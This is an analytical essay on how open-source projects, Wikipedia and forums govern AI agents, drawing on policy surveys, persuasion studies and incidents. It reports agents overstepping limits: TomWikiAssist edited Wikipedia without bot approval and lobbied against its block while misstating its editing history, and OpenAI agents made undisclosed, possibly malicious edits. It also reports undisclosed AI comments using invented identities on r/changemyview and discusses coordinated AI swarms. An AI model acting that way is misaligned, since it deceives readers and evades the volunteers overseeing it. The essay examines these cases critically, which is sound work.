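Even 9% greatly understates how many projects exclude autonomous agents. A rule that a person must understand and test every change rules out an agent that submits code without anyone looking at it. On that reading, at least two-thirds of the policies exclude autonomous agents, explicitly or by implication. Only three allow full automation.

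A policy that excludes agents only implicitly can cause trouble. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared six open-source organisations and found that only LLVM, which makes tools for building programs, and matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, dealt with autonomous agents explicitly. When an agent sent changes to both matplotlib and SymPy, a mathematics library, matplotlib could point to its ban, but SymPy's members realised that their policy assumed a person was in charge. Someone proposed an amendment within days, but the project closed the proposal without adopting it, and the question was still open in May.

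Rules about conversation are rarer than rules about code, and much stricter:

| Use of AI in | Policies with a rule | Permit or encourage | Forbid | Share of rules that forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 276 | 234 | 42 | 15% |
| Issues, bug reports and security | 88 | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Comments and other communication | 119 | 41 | 78 | 66% |

Many projects have therefore decided on their own to accept machine-written code in pull requests but to expect a person to discuss it. DuckDB, a database project, says that comments "are expected to be written by humans" and that it may hide those it believes an AI wrote. Tests can check code, but a maintainer who asks why the author chose one method over another is partly checking whether the author understands the change. A fluent answer from a model doesn't show whether the author does. The rule puts people who write poor English at a disadvantage,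 and a few projects, such as Directus, let contributors use AI to refine or translate what they write.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) earlier found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI. The later study's figure is five points higher, but it covers more projects and classifies the policies differently, so the difference may be weak evidence of a trend towards permission. The rules are changing quickly. Of 92 files devoted to AI policy that Hora and colleagues tracked, projects created 84 in 2026 and had already revised about half.

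### One agent, four projects

Whether a project accepts an agent's fix for a small bug can depend on how its rules are worded. The Zig programming language project would refuse the fix, even if a person had reviewed it, because it accepts no AI-generated content, "whether it be code or prose".

LLVM would not accept an agent as a contributor, but it might accept code the agent wrote. Its policy requires a person to read everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions during the review. Under the policy, "the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for their contributions." LLVM also bars AI from issues set aside for beginners, presumably because they are meant to teach newcomers as much as to fix bugs.

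Vitest, a testing tool, lets an agent submit its fix and asks for a human response afterwards. Maintainers label a pull request "maybe automated" if it seems to have had no human involvement, and it closes after three days "unless a real person responds". Adding the label takes maintainers seconds, and the agent's operator has to do the next piece of work. But an agent can also write the reply, and the maintainer then has to judge whether a person wrote it.

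Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, would welcome the agent. It calls AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and tells agents to resolve or reply to comments from its review bots. It asks contributors to include their prompts or session logs if possible, which would let a reviewer see what the operator wanted and what the agent did.

Some projects address the agent directly. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells fully autonomous agents to "STOP, and UPDATE your memory or configuration to EXCLUDE llama.cpp" from their targets. Like the Discourse plugin's instruction to read a forum's rules, this works only if the agent fetches the text and follows it. But it takes almost no effort to add, and it may turn away agents whose operators never thought about the matter.

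Even an agent that always discloses its role will break some project's rules. RustPython wants contributors to name the tool and model in a line beginning "Assisted-by" and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that some coding agents add by default. Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". ClickHouse, a database project, doesn't ask for disclosure because it considers AI an ordinary tool, like a keyboard. A shared disclosure format would help honest operators more than more policies from individual projects, because they could then set up their agents once.

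### Limits on who may send changes

Written rules don't stop pull requests from people who ignore them, so GitHub has added controls that apply before a review begins. Since 17 June 2026, GitHub has let projects cap how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub extended the cap to whole organisations. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* says that an agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, so running more agents from one account doesn't raise that limit.

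Projects set very different limits on how many pull requests a contributor can have open at once. Kilo Code, a coding agent, asks contributors to keep to three. GitHub lets projects set a cap anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, set it at 20 for GRASS, a mapping program, to avoid hindering regular contributors, and left the list of exempt people empty so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

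GitHub quotes maintainers who are pleased with the cap, including one from AutoGPT who says it has made them want to review pull requests again. Raskin and colleagues' data is less encouraging, because the 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had opened only one. A cap would stop the account that opened 52, if enough of them were open in one repository, but it has no effect on accounts that each open a single pull request. Flagged pull requests also didn't fall noticeably after the cap arrived, with 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July. These counts are weak evidence, because the cap is optional and had been available for only six weeks.

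Vouching deals better with strangers who contribute only once. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, wrote Vouch, a tool that lets a project turn away contributors until a trusted member has vouched for them. Ghostty also keeps a public list of people it has denounced for bad AI contributions. The list blocks them from contributing again, and other projects may use it. Lists of vouched and denounced people are more useful when projects share them, but one maintainer's mistake can then shut somebody out of many projects. Vouching is hardest on people who know nobody, including the beginners whom projects need as future maintainers.

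GitHub plans to automatically exempt contributors from its cap if they have had a change merged, have an old enough account or belong to the organisation. A merged change is fairly good evidence of useful work. Account age is weaker evidence, since an operator can open accounts now and use them next year.

Projects can also refuse all pull requests from strangers. In February 2026, GitHub introduced settings that turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators, the people who can already change the code. In June, it added a similar restriction for issues. When pull requests are restricted to collaborators, everyone else can still comment on the ones collaborators open. An uninvited agent can therefore no longer offer code but can still join the conversation, which is the opposite of what most projects' own rules on conversation call for.

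Codeberg, a smaller code host, uses its terms of service to ban AI-generated contributions in all its projects, according to Raskin and colleagues. Projects there don't have to write their own policies, but people who want to work with agents have to go elsewhere.

Restricting outsiders reduces the review workload but doesn't make the remaining contributors safe. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that two of the best-known recent attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, spread through releases from developer accounts that people already trusted. Neither a cap nor a ban on strangers would have blocked them. Projects that let trusted people's agents skip review would be more exposed to such attacks.

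Some projects now exclude people they don't know while giving their own agents more to do. MacManus's *PRs NOT Welcome* (2026) reports that tldraw and Flue refuse all outside pull requests, partly because an AI usually wrote them, and have their own agents write the changes instead. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had almost 800 pull requests and over 1,000 issues waiting by late June. Its maintainers now use agents to sort through them, reproduce bugs, write fixes and review the results before a person merges anything. These maintainers evidently don't object to machine-written code, but would rather give the instructions themselves than work out what a stranger told an agent to do.

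## Whether a machine author is a reason to refuse good work

Projects such as tldraw refuse code from strangers but have their own agents write code, so they do not object to a machine author as such. Other communities do object, and Wikipedia is the best place to examine their reasons, because its volunteers have approved useful bots for more than twenty years but banned AI-written article text in March 2026.

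The case against bans on machine-written work is that editors should judge the work itself. An encyclopedia exists to give readers accurate articles. Anyone can check a sentence against its source, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence. If an editor deletes a correct sentence because a program wrote it, readers get a worse article.

Online communities have long tended to accept people's work without asking who they are. Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, and nobody asks them for a degree. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) includes Barkeep49, who prefers not to disclose his real name, among the influential editors who praise the ban. Supporters of agents can fairly ask why a community that trusts him without knowing who he is needs to know what an agent is.

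A pseudonym hides only which person is writing. Other editors can still assume that the writer, like nearly everyone, has to sleep, has put in some effort, would rather not lose a reputation that took years to build, and can remember a correction.

A joke from 2006 shows how much depends on those assumptions. Geiger (2011), in *Critical Point of View*, describes that year's election for Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes that all other procedures have failed to resolve. Any editor with 1,000 edits could stand. An administrator called Tawker entered AntiVandalBot, a program he ran to undo vandalism, and when people objected, a protest appeared under the bot's name saying "Bots are editors too!" The bot easily met the requirement, but because it made edits whenever Tawker left it running, its total was not evidence of the long interest in the project that 1,000 edits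 would suggest in a person.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Under the 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, a program is a bot if nobody needs to make further decisions after launching it, which fits an autonomous agent well. The operator opens a separate account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and identifies their own account on its user page. They then file a request that describes exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions where other editors agreed that the task should be done. Operators should be editors in good standing with experience of that kind of task.

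Next, a technically skilled volunteer from the Bot Approvals Group usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes while other editors comment. If the group approves the task, the bot's account gets a flag that hides its edits from the list of recent changes by default. A completely new task usually needs a new request. Bots may normally make up to 20 edits a minute, and any administrator may immediately block an unapproved bot.

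An autonomous agent would struggle to get through this process. If it chooses its own subjects, its operator can't state precisely what it will do. Unsupervised bots also may not make changes that depend on context, with rare exceptions. Under the policy, even spelling corrections are changes of this kind, so writing a whole article is far beyond the limit.

Under the policy, operators are also not supposed to use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot. Wikipedia therefore lets software edit articles but expects a person to handle discussion. Many open-source projects similarly accept machine-written code but forbid machine-written comments.

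The policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence, without which "you can get in trouble even if your driving skills are fine." That is a good answer to an operator who could have applied for approval and didn't. It is less convincing for an agent that chooses its own subjects, because Wikipedia offers almost no form of approval that such an agent could get.

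Even an approved bot that does its job correctly can cause trouble. HagermanBot, which started in December 2006, added signatures to comments that people had forgotten to sign. Editors had long done this by hand, and Tawker, a member of the approvals group, approved the bot within about a day, with no other editors taking part. But people had fixed only some of the comments, sometimes weeks late, while the bot fixed all of them immediately, and a growing number of editors objected. According to Geiger, the dispute ended with a way for people to opt out and a principle that one administrator put as "bots ought to be better behaved than people". The objectors disliked the combined effect of a program making all these edits, though they didn't dispute the accuracy of any single one, so judging contributions one at a time would have missed the problem.

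### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an autonomous agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It ran on OpenClaw and used Claude, Anthropic's model. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, gave it a general direction, and the agent chose the articles and published its edits without showing them to him first. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes his explanation: "There was a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia."

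The agent wrote an article on Long Bets, a project for public wagers about the future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account, describes the article as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it. The agent soon replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, it admitted that it had not sought approval as a bot and said that going ahead was a plausible interpretation of the rules. The administrator Ilyas Lebleu, known on the site as Chaotic Enby, blocked the agent.

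Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, and editors went there to ask about the agent's purpose and operator. The agent answered at length and volunteered what it said was its operator's full name. It then posted what amounted to a formal complaint about an editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's civility rule because the editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It also described questions about the operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. Since the block kept the agent off the noticeboard for such complaints, it asked any uninvolved editor to file one on its behalf. Wikipedia's administrators then removed its access to the talk page too.

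In *The Interrogation*, a blog post dated 12 March, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block fair but made the argument from merit, complaining that editors had barely mentioned its edits, which it said "cited verifiable sources". The post is poor evidence of what an agent does unprompted, because Jacobs said he "might have suggested" writing about the episode.

The agent also claimed to check its citations through databases such as Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, but such a check can confirm that a paper exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it. In another passage that Gizmodo quoted, the agent wrote that it had "been editing for weeks" before the block, although press accounts date its first edits to that week. It may have been right about Long Bets, but other editors could not safely take its word for the quality of its work.

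Jacobs called the ban an overreaction. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes his impression that people were "really quite disoriented and terrified by it". Some editors were alarmed, and one wrote in a discussion of AI agents that the project would be destroyed. But the block was justifiable without that alarm, because a simple spelling bot running without approval could also have been blocked.

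### What the new guideline forbids

The new guideline was not the reason for the block. Editors adopted the guideline on 20 March, and the agent had already described the block in a post on 12 March. The agent's new articles did break an older guideline, adopted on 24 November 2025, under which language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

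The new version covers existing articles too. It prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content" on English-language Wikipedia, with two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's refinements to their own writing if they review them first and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to help translate an article from another language edition if they know the original language well enough.

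Lebleu proposed the guideline with help from a volunteer group that cleans up AI-written text. Quartz reports a vote of 40 to 2, and Adair describes overwhelming support in a discussion of more than 40 editors. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) quote Lebleu's explanation that editors had been divided before but that "cautious optimism" was turning to "genuine worry".

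The guideline's stated reason is that AI-written text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", including the requirement that readers can verify every claim. "Often" allows for some text that violates none of them, so the ban is a shortcut that refuses some good text to spare editors from checking all of it. Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales similarly said in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that "you can't really trust it enough" to let AI edit directly. This reason would no longer apply if models became reliable enough.

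Barkeep49 told Adair that it was important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans". That reason would still apply if models improved, so people who agree with Barkeep49 need not change their minds after a good test of agents' accuracy, though people who agree with Wales might.

Wales did see a use for agents in alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. The same approach could have filled the gaps Jacobs noticed. An agent would list missing subjects and possible sources, and a person would decide which subjects deserved articles and write them.

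### How much volunteers can check

Lebleu worried mainly about how much agents could produce. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu said. If an agent finished an article every ten minutes, it would produce 144 a day. A volunteer who needed half an hour to check each one against its sources would take 72 hours to check them all.

This supports a rate limit. If the agent wrote two articles a day, checking them would take a volunteer only an hour. As with pull requests, that would be worthwhile if enough of the articles were sound. But volunteers may be less willing to check an agent's articles than to write their own, and because they are unpaid, they can refuse work they find dull.

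A limit on volume would have to cover all agents together, since thousands of slow ones could produce more than volunteers can check. Some editors argued that an existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents, but others pointed out that an agent can work at a person's pace. If only a few agents are editing, and each works at that pace, volume is a poor reason to refuse them.

The bot policy allows 20 edits a minute, or 28,800 a day, without expecting anyone to read them all. This works because a fixed-rule bot makes the same kind of edit each time, so a trial on a small sample is informative about the rest. A sample can be informative about an agent too, but less so. If editors checked 50 randomly chosen articles and found no serious error, they could work out the highest error rate r that would still have a 5% chance of producing such a clean sample:

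(1 − r)^50 = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.058

The editors could then be fairly confident that fewer than about 6% of the agent's articles had serious errors. But that estimate applies only to articles like those in the sample. If the operator switched to another model, or the agent moved from forecasting to medicine, the editors would have to start again.

Wikipedia could run such a trial in a separate area for drafts and compare the agent's error rate with that of new human editors. If the agent did no worse, the guideline's stated reason would support a label, a limit and repeated spot checks more than a complete ban.

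The case for exclusion is stronger for agents that never apply for approval. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit its pages without disclosure or approval. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes some of these as "potentially malicious edits" that tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation complained that volunteers and its security staff have to find and undo such activity. It asked that AI systems at least be easy to identify so that site owners can choose how to deal with them, and labels would help even a site that wants to refuse every agent.

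### Places meant for learning or conversation

Some tasks are useful partly because a beginner does them. Matplotlib and LLVM reserve some easy issues for new human contributors. Labeling an agent's work doesn't protect these tasks, because a beginner can't do a task that an agent has already done. A rate limit only slows the loss. If beginners' tasks are scarce, a project has good reason to exclude agents from them, but that doesn't justify refusing an agent's fix for a difficult bug that has been open for years. On Wikipedia, the same reasoning could justify keeping agents away from a list of simple repairs set aside for newcomers. It would hardly apply to the Long Bets article unless a newcomer had been hoping to write it.

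Hacker News has a broader purpose to protect. It bans generated and AI-edited comments and states in the rule that the site "is for conversation between humans". Someone who describes there how their company failed may want to hear from others who have lost one, which a model never has, even if it could write a better-informed reply. The commenter who opposed the rule because value lies in content assumed that readers want only information, but many evidently want company as well.

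Chess sites have dealt with a similar problem for years, because programs play far better than any person and people still want to play each other. Lichess, a free chess site, gives programs their own labelled accounts. People can challenge these accounts, but the accounts can't join the queue that pairs strangers for a game. A discussion site could likewise keep agents out of threads unless someone summons them.

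Labelling agents' comments would satisfy this objection only while agents were few. Readers can easily skip one labelled comment, but if agents wrote half of a thread, readers would have to search for the comments written by people. The objection therefore supports excluding agents, but only where members come for each other's company. Someone who asks a support forum about a broken printer mainly wants it fixed. Few people read an encyclopedia article to feel connected to its author, so Barkeep49's preference for human writers is more a choice about what kind of project Wikipedia should be than a service to readers.

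Hacker News's rule also affects people its reason doesn't seem to cover. An engineer in São Paulo may have a useful opinion about a database and ask a model to correct the English before posting it. The idea is still the engineer's, and a person is still taking part in the conversation. *the echo of authenticity* (2026), a machine-written summary of the debate over the rule, lists accessibility and usefulness to non-native speakers among the objections.

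The site can give two reasons for including edited comments in its ban. Moderators can rarely tell whether a model corrected a comment or invented it, so if editing were allowed, anyone could claim that a generated comment was only edited. Models also tend to rewrite more than people ask them to, and the result may sound like everyone else's edited comments. Both reasons are sensible, but the ban mostly burdens honest writers with weaker English. They have to post text that readers may take less seriously, while fluent writers lose almost nothing by obeying.

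Wikipedia's exception for refining one's own writing is more lenient toward these writers. It is also easier to enforce on Wikipedia than on a forum, because other editors can check an article against its sources even if a machine changed the wording. Readers of a forum comment about someone's own experience have no such sources, and they believe it partly because it is in the writer's own words. One compromise might be to allow translation if the writer also posts the original. Readers who know the original language could then check the translation, and the writer would have had to write something first.

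### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, that software posing as a person does harm the way counterfeit money does. A forged banknote cheats whoever accepts it and makes everyone more suspicious of genuine notes. Dennett reasoned that people naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, so if they can't rely on that instinct online, they will lose trust in each other. He wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them on, with severe penalties for companies. He also wanted technology that would mark AI output, much as hidden patterns help machines recognise banknotes.

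The argument from merit doesn't address the loss of trust that unlabelled agents can cause, because that harm doesn't depend on whether their comments are correct. If an unlabelled agent gives excellent advice for a year and then somebody exposes it, readers will wonder whether every other helpful stranger on the site is an agent too. The suspicion among students in the Thanksgiving experiment's human-only threads gives some support to this fear.

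But Dennett's argument against counterfeit people supports labeling AI agents and penalizing disguise, not excluding them. A banknote with "specimen" printed across it isn't counterfeit. TomWikiAssist stopped posing as an ordinary editor when it put a notice on its user page. After that, Dennett's objection no longer applied to it, though the objections about approval and accuracy still did.

Labels work only if operators use them, and some operators have long expected unfair treatment if they do. In 2017 and 2018, Martin Monperrus and colleagues ran Repairnator, a bot that looked for failing tests in open-source projects and tried to fix the code. It submitted its patches under the name Luc Esape, an invented human developer, because the researchers believed people tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from colleagues. Human developers accepted five of the patches into their code.

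The developers judged the repairs good enough when they had no reason to suspect a machine had written them, which supports the argument from merit. This doesn't show how large the bias against bots was, because the same patches weren't also submitted under a bot's name. Code hosts accept less of the work that agents disclose as their own, but that doesn't settle the question either.

Repairnator also gave developers a reason other than prejudice to want to know who wrote a patch. One project asked Luc Esape to sign its contributor agreement, in which people confirm that they have the right to contribute their code. An invented person can't confirm this, however good the patch is. Each developer who discussed a patch with Luc Esape also extended goodwill to someone who didn't exist, which is the harm Dennett described.

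If a site deletes everything labelled as an agent's work, the people who run agents have a reason to leave the label off. In a translation carried by ForkLog, Lebleu said editors were "very fortunate that the bot operated openly", since other agents have an interest in hiding. A site that requires labels should therefore offer labelled agents something in return, such as an approved task or a place to submit drafts that someone will read.

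### Whether agents have a claim of their own

Hardly anyone argues that agents should be members because of what they might want or deserve. Jacobs instead pointed to gaps in the encyclopedia. TomWikiAssist came closest to such an argument in its conduct complaint, where it claimed the protection Wikipedia gives human contributors. But in its blog post, it conceded that Wikipedia's procedures assume somebody "who has standing, who persists across sessions", and that it did not clearly fit that description. It had told editors that it chose its subjects because they were interesting, but later wrote that it had no clear answer to what that meant.

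AntiVandalBot's protest against "utter bot abuse" in 2006 was Tawker's joke. The LessWrong reader who wanted agents to be free to speak about their own welfare was serious, but was asking for much less than membership. If an agent turned out to have interests that people ought to hear about, a site could provide one labelled page for such statements without letting the agent write encyclopedia articles or vote on other people's comments.

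## Manipulation and how far a label protects readers

Labelling an AI agent answers Dennett's objection to software that poses as a person, but it does less about other ways of misleading people. A labelled agent may argue so skilfully that readers accept a weak case. An operator may leave the label off, so readers trust the agent as they would a person. Or an operator may run hundreds of accounts to make an opinion few people hold seem popular. A remedy for one problem can be useless against another, and one project can combine them. The best-known case of undisclosed AI in a human forum combined skilled argument with disguise.

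### The experiment on r/changemyview

People post their opinions on r/changemyview, a Reddit community, for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the researchers' method and analyses the replies, which Reddit later let the moderators release.

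For each post, the researchers' system generated sixteen possible replies. A model judged them in a tournament, and the winner appeared after a random delay. The researchers compared three versions. The generic version used no personal information about the post's author. The personalised version used another model's guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their past posts. The third version used a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The released archive holds 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so the 34 accounts nearly always commented only once in a thread and seldom had to defend what they had written.

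In a statement reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said they had checked every comment by hand for harmful content. The accounts were therefore not strictly autonomous agents, though this made no difference to the people reading them. Comments written under invented identities still passed the check. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that described being a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

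Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a profession or a trauma. These claims were false because software wrote the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the wording of the comments but not which ones earned deltas, so their count doesn't show whether the false claims made the comments more persuasive.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reported that posters gave deltas to about 18% of the personalised comments, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model. The rate for human users was about 3%. Personalising comments by guessing at posters' private characteristics therefore made almost no difference to the rate.

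The comparison with human users is weak. The human rate counts all comments, including jokes, questions and short asides that were never going to change anyone's mind. If half the human comments were like that, the rate for serious attempts would be 6%, not 3%. Few people draft sixteen replies and post only the best, and an honest person wouldn't invent a career as a trauma counsellor to support an argument. A delta is also easy to give, and it records what an author says soon after reading, so the change of mind may not last. The experiment shows that undisclosed AI comments could regularly win deltas in a real forum, but it doesn't show that AI argues several times better than people.

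The researchers told the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Telling participants could indeed have changed how people behaved, but the researchers could have asked the moderators first. The moderators had worked with other research teams and did not object when OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts.

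Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first declined to stop publication, because it considered the project's insights important and its risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published and it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

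### How well one agent persuades

Later experiments compared AI with people on more equal terms. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers paid the persuaders to prepare and offered £1,000 to the best.

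| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

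The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A site could therefore limit a persuasive agent's influence by capping the length of its replies, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so a length cap alone might have less effect. Even without a cap, the AI's lead over a person may be smaller on a forum, because the experiment stopped people from pasting text or drafting while they waited. Someone on a forum can spend an evening on a reply and fill it with sources, though they can't do that in a thousand threads at once.

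When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single argument with an agent is thus unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. It is unknown whether the effects of daily contact with the same agent, which a forum's regular members might have, would add up.

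Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but the added facts were often wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% under this instruction. False claims didn't persuade people better than true ones, and a model told to invent information did no better than one told to use facts. It is just easier to produce many claims if some of them may be false.

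Readers can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A forum has an advantage because other members can check a claim and reply to it, while the participants in these experiments were alone with their partner.

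Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, which fits the small difference between the personalised and generic versions on r/changemyview. Stopping agents from reading people's old posts would therefore do little to make the agents less persuasive, and is worthwhile mainly for privacy. Conversation mattered more, since GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single 200-word message. The single message still had about 71% of the conversation's effect (1 ÷ 1.41), so a site that let an agent answer only once would remove less than a third of that effect.

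All these participants were paid, and they gave a political discussion several minutes of attention, much more than people give a long comment they scroll past.

### What a label changes

Telling readers that AI wrote an argument does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

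The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase differed by 0.11 points between messages with the AI label and messages with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label might therefore weaken a message's effect by up to about a sixth, but a much larger reduction is unlikely. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older participants were the only group that differed. Messages persuaded them less with the AI label than with the human label.

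Few participants in the experiment had firm views on these policies, so there was plenty of persuasion for a label to reduce. But the label described the model as an expert, and a plain "Automated" tag might inspire less confidence. Participants also read only one message and didn't talk to its author. Still, people can also be persuaded in conversation when they know they are talking to an AI. Participants in the election experiments of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* knew this, and the AI still shifted their preferences by more than political advertising usually does. About a third of the effect lasted over a month.

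Other experiments found that disclosure can reduce cooperation. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had nearly 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. In each round, both players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain more by betraying a partner who cooperates. Bots that players took for people drew more cooperation than real people did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers revealed that the partner was a bot.

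Newer results are mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people who learned that some advice came from an AI rated its source as less competent, but rated the advice itself no lower and were just as willing to use it. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a health authority. In a third, people found arguments labeled as coming from an AI less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as coming from a human.

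These findings fit together if a label mainly changes what people think of the speaker. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has to guess what the partner will do, so the outcome depends on beliefs about the partner. Someone who reads an argument for importing cheaper medicines can weigh the reasons without knowing who wrote them. The third experiment in the survey looks like an exception, but its participants rated how persuasive an argument was, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people's views changed. They cite earlier research showing that the two don't always go together. A reader may rate an argument lower because a machine wrote it and still be partly persuaded by it.

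A rough sum, with invented figures, shows what follows for forums:

shift in opinion = effect of the reasons + effect of trusting the speaker

A label should weaken a comment more when the comment persuades through trust in the writer than when it persuades through reasons. Suppose that a comment full of statistics moves readers by 10 points, 9 through its reasons and 1 through trust. A label that halves the trust leaves a shift of 9.5. Suppose that a comment about personal experience also moves readers by 10 points, but 2 come from reasons and 8 from trust. The same label then leaves a shift of 6, and probably less, because a reader who knows that software wrote the comment has no reason to believe that the experience happened. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a label to weaken AI messages more when they sound more personal.

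A label would therefore have undermined many of the comments on r/changemyview, but it does little to protect readers from an agent that openly produces 37 claims in a conversation. Readers also can't tell from the label what the operator wants. Under a post about back pain, "Automated account run by a mattress company" is a more useful warning than "Automated account" because it gives readers a reason to ask what the agent left out.

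A label also lowers trust in useful agents. A support agent may need someone to follow its instructions for ten minutes before a printer works again, and some people will give up sooner if they know it is software. The effect depends on the task. The discussions about AI in healthcare showed that a bot can raise neglected arguments just as openly under an AI's name.

### When one operator looks like a crowd

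People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that agents could exploit this. They define a swarm as a set of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, work towards a common goal in different tones of voice, and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision. Such accounts could join many communities, voice the same opinion in each community's own style, and like each other's posts. To readers, this would look like agreement among people who had never met.

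Agreement is good evidence only if people reached their opinions separately. Statisticians express this with an effective number of independent opinions. If n people make estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the average is as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 100 people and no correlation, the answer is 100. With a correlation of only 0.1, it falls to about 9. A hundred accounts that all argue what one operator told them to argue have a correlation close to 1, so together they are worth one opinion. Human members influence each other too, so no real forum reaches the ideal, but a swarm makes matters worse while the thread appears to be getting livelier.

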